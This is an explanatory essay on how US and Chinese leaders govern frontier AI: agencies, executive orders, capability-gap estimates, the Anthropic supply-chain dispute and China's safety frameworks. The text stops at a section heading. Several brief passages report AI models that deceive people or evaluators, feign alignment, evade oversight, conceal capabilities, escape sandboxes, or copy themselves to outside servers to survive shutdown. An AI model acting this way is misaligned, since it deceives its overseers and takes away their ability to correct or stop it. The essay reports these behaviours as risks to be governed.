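# US and Chinese leaders as stewards of frontier AI, and whether their interests align

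## Who governs frontier AI in Washington and Beijing

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, credits American developers with 50 models and Chinese developers with 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The companies decide what to build, but the two governments can decide what they must disclose or test and to whom they may sell. Some critics think the leaders of one or both countries are unfit to make those decisions. Others answer that the leaders' fitness matters less than their interests, because both governments want economic growth and security, and a serious AI accident would damage both.

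### Frontier models and severe harms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The label moves as new models come out, and a model usually loses it within a year. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models. A user who runs such a model on private machines can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies.

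Security-relevant governance means rules and testing aimed at severe harms from cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. It does not include rules on content, privacy or consumer protection.

In a cyberattack, someone could give a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser and get back working code that takes over the computers of people who have not updated it. A model could also help someone make a biological weapon by coaching a person with little training through the production of a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down.

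Evidence on the last of these is the hardest to interpret. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) cite developers' own reports of models that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight. They call the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing.

### Washington

No American agency decides whether a frontier model may go on sale. Several can assess part of the risk, but none is clearly responsible for deciding when the government should review a model before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on who does what in both capitals.

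The White House sets the direction of US AI policy, mostly by executive order. The main one is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to Asia Society, the order directs national security agencies to work with government model testers on a classified test of hacking ability. The results determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". The government then encourages the developer of such a model to submit it for up to 30 days of testing before release, but the developer can refuse. A later president can also revoke the order. Trump scrapped Joe Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence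 Innovation and Security* (2026).

Several offices want a share of this work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, helped draft the June order and has bid to lead. The National Security Agency has far more influence within the government and deep cyber expertise. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has the longest practical record in one narrow field. Since April 2024, it has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

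The Treasury matters because Trump gave its secretary, Scott Bessent, the lead in trade negotiations with China, and the planned AI dialogue between the two governments grew out of those negotiations. The department has little history in AI, and Bessent's staff is small.

The Commerce Department has the strongest legal powers. It uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Asia Society reports that officials have also applied export law to a model, barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because they feared adversaries would break its safeguards. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license or block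 a model.

CAISI is also very small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Asia Society relays a report that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations, but two more came out in July. The Associated Press found that by November publication had stopped, the centre had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

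Congress could make any of the voluntary arrangements compulsory. It also controls budgets and can investigate, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) did in a November report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. States can pass binding AI laws too. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one by statute. AI companies have lobbied Washington to end state regulation.

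One oddity of vocabulary affects almost every American document since September 2026. Trump signed an order that month telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition: the new term covers whatever existing US law already calls artificial intelligence. A federal "SI" policy may therefore concern a chatbot or a tool that sorts tax forms. The order applies to executive-branch papers and leaves statutes alone, and the president's science adviser has yet to propose a fuller definition, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. CAISI has changed its name to match and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. (The older name stays in use below, since the centre's published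 evaluations carry it.)

Researchers use "superintelligence", normally one word, to mean AI far beyond human ability in every domain. The White House means the whole AI industry when it promises continued American leadership in "SI". The two senses are easily confused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, by which he means a technology that does not exist yet.

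### Beijing

In China, the Communist Party's top leaders outrank every ministry, and Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among several of these leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, supervises the internet regulator and has a role in national security, so Asia Society expects warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly through him. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science. Another vice premier, He Lifeng, handles trade talks with the United States.

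The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the closest thing to a licensing power in either country. Providers of generative AI services go through its filing and registration system, and developers of large foundation models must undergo a security assessment. "Security" has a broad meaning here, since the CAC oversees online information, public opinion, algorithms and data, and its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Much of this oversight is content control, so the fact that these requirements are compulsory does not show how much they address security in a narrower sense.

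Two other bodies oversee the industry's growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates investment and computing infrastructure. Neither specialises in the risks of frontier models. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the rank to direct either body.

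China's key document on severe AI harms is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it in September 2024 with the national computer emergency team and under CAC guidance, and released a second version a year later. Version 2.0 covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, and it introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society considers it the closest China has come to an official list of frontier risks.

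The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes, but it only partly resembles them. Singer and colleagues found that it is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under MIIT, and that its main tasks are to represent China abroad and advise the government. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do. A few have checked whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, though outsiders cannot always judge the quality of the work.

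As of 2025, China also had no general AI statute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that year that the State Council, China's cabinet, had been working on one since mid-2023. A 2024 Party resolution proposed an "AI security oversight system".

Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who can give orders. The briefing focuses mainly on how this affects talks between the two governments. The gap matters just as much for domestic rules, since a regulator with no testers has to rely on a company's own account of what its model can do.

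### How far Chinese models trail

The best current estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November 2026. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap may already be wider.

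The US government's newest overall estimate of the lag is nearly the same and comes with a full account of its method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

To get there CAISI borrowed item response theory, a technique for marking exams in which the questions vary in difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

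pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated model capabilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty matches its capability. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success, which would raise that chance to about 91 percent. CAISI calculates the lag in months by finding the earlier American model with the same score and counting back to its release.

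Results vary widely by task, which a single score for "overall capability" doesn't show. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on a set of Stanford math contest problems, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards off, so their capability scores reflect more than the public can use.

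The same spread is a reason to be cautious about gaps measured in percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Stanford's index put it at 2.7 percent in the spring. Such figures depend heavily on the test, because on easy tests every model scores near the top and the gap nearly disappears. Measuring the gap in months is more useful for policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* to ask how large a lead would ever feel large enough.

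It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. In May 2026 CAISI placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and charted a widening gap. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder objected that an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady, and suspected CAISI of a political agenda. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks, with Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind by mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

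Individual model releases can shift these readings. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its general scores also overstated its ability in the most dangerous skills. In the joint test reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32.2 percent at turning browser flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained the most severe level of access in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

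Tom's Hardware estimates that two American measures could widen the gap to as much as nine months. Commerce has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) harder. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, but several leading Chinese developers deny this.

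### Five tests of stewardship

Stewardship is a government's care for public safety in how people build and use AI. Care is hard to observe, so each of the five tests below includes a sign an outsider could look for.

| Test | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Seeing the risk | Official documents name particular severe harms, precisely enough for someone to test for them |
| Knowing what firms do | Government testers examine frontier models before release |
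| Acting | Officials delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of a severe risk, even at a cost to a domestic company |
| Accepting checks | An evaluator, court or legislature publishes findings that embarrass the leadership and keeps its powers afterwards |
| Dealing reliably with rivals | A commitment to the other government outlasts a quarrel or a change of officials |

The table leaves out speeches because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. The signs it does list can be misread, because a government might withdraw a model over a trade dispute or because the model answered a political question too freely, and neither would count as acting on a severe risk.

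## The case that US leaders are poor stewards

Critics of American leaders often start with speeches, which are easy to make, and there were many in autumn 2026. In early September a researcher leaving Anthropic warned that the company and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. The warning went viral, and within days dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

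President Trump responded on Truth Social on 14 September that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* prints the post in full. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing, as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports.

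Other leaders rely more on competition with China to argue against a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that AI companies could "self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also reports that he thought the industry's fears about human extinction were overstated.

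Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Mike Nellis, who founded and sold an AI company, quotes and rejects this view in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026).

### Seeing the risk

*Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, claims that Trump "has not even begun to understand the global risks". The piece is openly hostile to him, but the charge is common, and Trump gives critics reason to make it when he calls the subject a "hoax".

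But the same leaders have also said quite different things. Trump had earlier favoured "kill switches" for shutting down dangerous systems. In the week of the killer-robots remark, Cruz said on a television talk show, "This is scary stuff". He was also backing a bill on nuclear and biological threats that the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was drafting.

Official documents are better evidence than either sort of remark, but they are uneven. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House called on lawmakers to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these goals addresses the severe harms that security-relevant governance covers.

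The June executive order, by contrast, set up a classified test of hacking ability. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, had already found in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that the administration had rolled back much of the government's work on AI but kept the parts on cybersecurity and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). He found that it kept them because officials recognised that catastrophes in those areas could damage national security.

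The president publicly dismissed worries about frontier AI while his own agencies were testing for some of the dangers, which makes it harder for any official to ask a company to do something burdensome. This is a fairer complaint than the false claim that Washington's leaders see no danger.

### Knowing what firms do

Developers give federal testers access to frontier models voluntarily. The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary.

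Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. AI systems now do more of the development work, and less of their reasoning is visible. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argues that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, doubts that even the outside evaluators some companies have promised to embed would be enough.

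Some of the more useful criticism comes from the president's own party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told reporters he was glad the administration was doing some testing "informally" but wanted "a little more process around it". His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

Hawley's point is hard to answer. The current arrangement has given testers real access, but a company can end it at any time and is most likely to do so just after a bad result.

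### Acting

Congress has passed no binding safety rule for frontier models. The administration has not pressed for one, and has worked much harder to stop the states from writing their own.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their main tax bill that would have barred states from enforcing any regulation of AI models for ten years, as ABC News' *House GOP includes a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI* reported. That summer 99 of the 100 senators voted against it. In November Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, or in a separate bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The defence bill went ahead without the ban.

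Trump then acted alone, issuing late in 2025 what Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* describes as a moratorium on state AI rules. AP reports that several states have still been passing AI laws aggressively since then.

JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the technology industry and its allies wanted to remove state protections while refusing to support any meaningful federal ones. Conservatives have made a similar complaint. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSO, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah took the lead. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, said in Semafor's *Debatable* that she wanted a national standard that states could exceed.

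The administration has one clear counterexample to critics' claim that it never intervenes. Officials used export law to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, restricting a leading American model over a security risk even though this hurt its maker. But a one-off restriction gives the next developer no standard to meet in advance, and it mainly limits who may use a model that is already finished.

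### Accepting checks, and the Anthropic dispute

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

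In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices, under two statutes, naming it a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Defense Department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down in August. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" because the company had criticised it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other notice by two votes to one.

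That second case depended largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" had to involve malice, like the items before it, and Hegseth had made no finding of malice. The majority took the words to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law looks at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

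Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security functions that the department considered necessary and covered by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush nominated, dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

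The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is sceptical of the ruling. Its *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and kept using that version after the designation. The judges found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the notice before them, a conclusion the firm considers inconsistent with Lin's findings.

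In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 18 November, the administration asked the court to refuse. Samuel Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

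The department can reasonably argue that an elected government may not want a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its software will support. But it could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The label goes further because it also affects the department's contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

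Federal policy relies on AI companies to restrain themselves, but in this dispute the government penalised Anthropic for restrictions it had chosen. Any developer considering a new limit on its models now has to consider whether it might lose government business as a result. The dispute is little evidence of whether officials see severe risks, because neither of Anthropic's two restrictions concerned a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control.

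The courts have worked well as a check in this episode. Lin published a finding that embarrassed the government, and her injunction still binds it. Checks inside the executive branch look weaker, given that CAISI has been silent since the autumn.

### Dealing reliably with rivals

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, calls the China argument a "self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026). He points out that the administration that warns about China also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese buyers, and that the loudest supporters of acceleration have money in the industry. Hyams has a side too, as a board member of a political fund that backs AI guardrails.

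The chip sales are hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement to a House committee that keeping advanced chips away from other countries was "very important", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. A rival could not easily tell which policy would last.

The second contradiction some critics see, between Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" and his talks with Xi Jinping, is weaker because a government can refuse global rules and still talk to one rival about accidents. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues had asked for more in September, when they urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement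 on guardrails for frontier models, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports.

### The administration's defence

Trump made the first part of the defence in his September post: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" TechRadar replied that no federal AI regulation exists. That is true of laws written for AI, but the Fable 5 restriction and the Anthropic label show that the government can badly hurt an AI company when it wants to.

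None of those powers gives the public a general assurance that a developer has tested its model for severe risks before releasing it. Criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm, export law governs foreign access, and procurement law governs what the government and its contractors buy. The criticism that Washington depends on companies' consent is therefore still valid.

The administration and its allies also argue that early rules could freeze a young technology. In March Johnson urged government to resist "the siren song of control", rely on existing structures, and adopt a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with an industry-backed political fund, counts roughly 1,200 AI proposals and laws across the states and says start-ups could not possibly keep up. Bessent also worries about regulatory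 capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He thinks the large labs would use regulation to shut out competitors.

This argument has considerable merit. Werbach, who is not an enthusiastic supporter of the administration, also thinks AI is changing too fast and is too uncertain for rigid rules. A detailed technical standard could be obsolete within a model generation.

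But many of the leading proposals in Congress would make companies report serious incidents or submit to continuous independent evaluation, which a developer could do however it built its models. The ten-year ban on state rules would have frozen far more than these proposals, because states could not have acted on anything they learned until the mid-2030s. A wish for one national standard explains why Congress might override state laws once it has written that standard, but not the attempt to remove them beforehand.

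Bessent's fear of regulatory capture is reasonable too. Greer shares it from the opposite side of the debate, and wants rules that do not entrench the largest companies. But self-policing is a strange remedy, because it lets the large labs decide how much scrutiny to accept.

The administration's best argument is that losing the lead would itself be a security disaster. Bessent said at the September event that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If the US alone slowed down, another government might end up with the most capable systems.

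Hyams answers that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and advance largely by distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. Bessent agrees about the distillation, which he calls stealing. But Chinese companies could catch up during an American pause, even if they would struggle to get much further. The American lead is about six or seven months, so a long pause could use up all of it, and the administration's case against one holds.

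That case does not apply to testing. Making the June order's review compulsory would delay a release by about a month at most, and the developer could work on its next model in the meantime. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner, a Democratic senator, argues that the country can do so without losing the race. Johnson's reply that a moratorium would help China addresses Bernie Sanders and the campaigners who want to halt frontier development, but it does not address Warner or Hawley.

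### Faults that would outlast these leaders

Some of what critics blame on Trump and his allies predates them. Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that even Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed minimal binding constraints on model development. A bipartisan House task force published a report in 2024, but no law followed. California's legislature passed a safety bill for advanced models that year, but Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it.

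Industry money would also remain in politics after a change of president. Leading the Future, the political fund linked to Leamer's group, started in 2025 with $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI. Major labs also badly outmatch governments on staff and computing power. When Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major labs spend in a week. A different American president would face the same imbalance and hear the same argument about China. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a centre-left technology industry group, complains that Washington does not take the race seriously enough.

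Congress has not divided neatly along party lines. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that large developers publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk, in exchange for a three-year override of state laws on AI development. The leaders of both parties showed little interest, according to WYSO, and Democrats preferred to wait for the midterm elections.

Other faults are more clearly those of the current leaders. The president called the warnings a hoax, and Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic when he could have changed suppliers. Neither lobbying nor a divided legislature forced them to do so. Industry supported the campaign against state laws, but Trump and the House Republican leaders revived it after nearly every Republican senator had voted it down.

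Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help show how much of the fault is Trump's. AP found in December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. If Congress passes a testing requirement and Trump vetoes it, much of the blame will be his. If the new majority cannot agree on one, the problem predates his presidency and will probably continue after it.

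## The case that China's leaders are poor stewards

China's top leaders warned publicly about AI several times in 2026, so their critics make a different complaint from the one Trump's critics make. They say the warnings require no sacrifice from Beijing and improve its standing abroad, while its actual rules protect the Party from unwelcome speech and its secrecy hides what goes wrong.

### Warnings from the top

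In late January, Xi Jinping told Party leaders at a study session that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but that China must not let new technology "spiral out of control". The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, treats this as a warning about AI. But in *Forum*, a collection of expert views from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi was discussing future technologies in general.

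The June warning came from Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader. He told business leaders in Dalian on 24 June that there were "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and that serious consequences could follow if governance fell behind. He also promoted China's economy as a "safe haven" in the speech, according to ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

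Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The official Xinhua summary, published in Beijing Review as *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), divides his speech into four observations, only one of them mainly about safety. In that observation, he said that AI must always stay under human control and called for new laws, technical early warning and emergency response systems. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that the others dealt with open source, cultural diversity and global governance. Xi also warned countries against "overstretching" national security, a complaint Beijing often makes about American export controls.

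Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically. She is unsure whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more struck by how prominent the subject was. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it only out of duty.

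Officials below Xi have been more precise. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Two weeks later the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of risks includes models that deceive evaluators, conceal their capabilities or acquire system permissions without authorisation. An outsider could check a model for any of these, so Beijing passes the test of seeing the risk, more because of its documents than Xi's speeches.

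### Are the warnings cheap talk?

The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* summarises why Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, doubts that China's leaders feel much urgency. American companies already use AI to develop better AI, which raises the fear of a feedback loop that people can no longer control. Chinese companies see such a loop as a "long way off" because they have too little computing power. He thinks Beijing worries more that someone will use AI to start a mass movement against the Party.

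At least one major state-affiliated think tank in China has reached a similar judgement about timing. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes a report in which the think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

If the leaders share that view, their warnings reveal little about their intent, because they give up almost nothing by issuing them. The diplomatic record gives this some support. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, says Beijing gave the Americans a "cold shoulder" when they first proposed leader-level talks on AI safety, partly because it resented export controls. He says it became willing to talk after seeing that the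 world wanted leadership from both countries and that talking had little downside. The episode is also evidence against Beijing's reliability in dealing with rivals, since it held back from talks about shared dangers partly because of a dispute over chips.

Beijing also responded awkwardly to the American debate in September. After Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace, the state newspaper China Daily called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

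In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, says she thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She sees the two positions as compatible. They are, but they are also convenient for Beijing, because they leave any slowing down to others.

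The chip shortage is weaker evidence of indifference than Chan suggests. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by months, which is too short a lag to make a danger remote. A co-founder of Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, has predicted that China will match Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, before the end of 2026. An American think tank expects this to happen in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Tang Jie, also of Z.ai, has said the company is aiming for superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

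Lu thinks Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged, and began talking about it more as those models approached the frontier. Leaders responding to real capabilities would behave this way, but so would leaders who wanted to reassure foreign customers, and the speeches don't show which motive they had. Critics are right that the speeches were easy to make, but they have not shown that the speakers disbelieve what they say.

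### Rules built to control speech

The criticism of Beijing's rules is better supported. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies" because the Party's political goals remain central to it. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that the authorities increasingly write political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI. A model can therefore do badly on an official Chinese safety test because it discusses a forbidden subject.

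Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says some companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the first generative AI rules and worked through the initial approvals. He says the process has since become more like registration, but developers must still run a series of tests and submit the results. He told ChinaTalk that this takes many employee hours, the overwhelming majority of them on political content and social issues.

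When Zhipu prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations, including rules that made it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. Scott Singer, another Carnegie researcher, contrasted China's rules, which focus more on information and data protection, with California's new AI law, which requires developers to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes a large number of deaths.

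Unlike Washington, Beijing can make developers take its tests, which helps it learn what firms are doing. But officials mostly learn whether a chatbot will embarrass the Party. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs separate safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies register for these by invitation.

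The leaders' record of action is similar. Officials are willing to impose costs on domestic companies. New rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the feature that let users create their own characters, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Regulators also slowed approvals for self-driving systems after a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode crashed in March 2025 and killed three students. Both interventions were expensive, and the second was plainly about physical safety, but neither passes the test because neither concerned a severe risk from a frontier model.

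### Standing abroad

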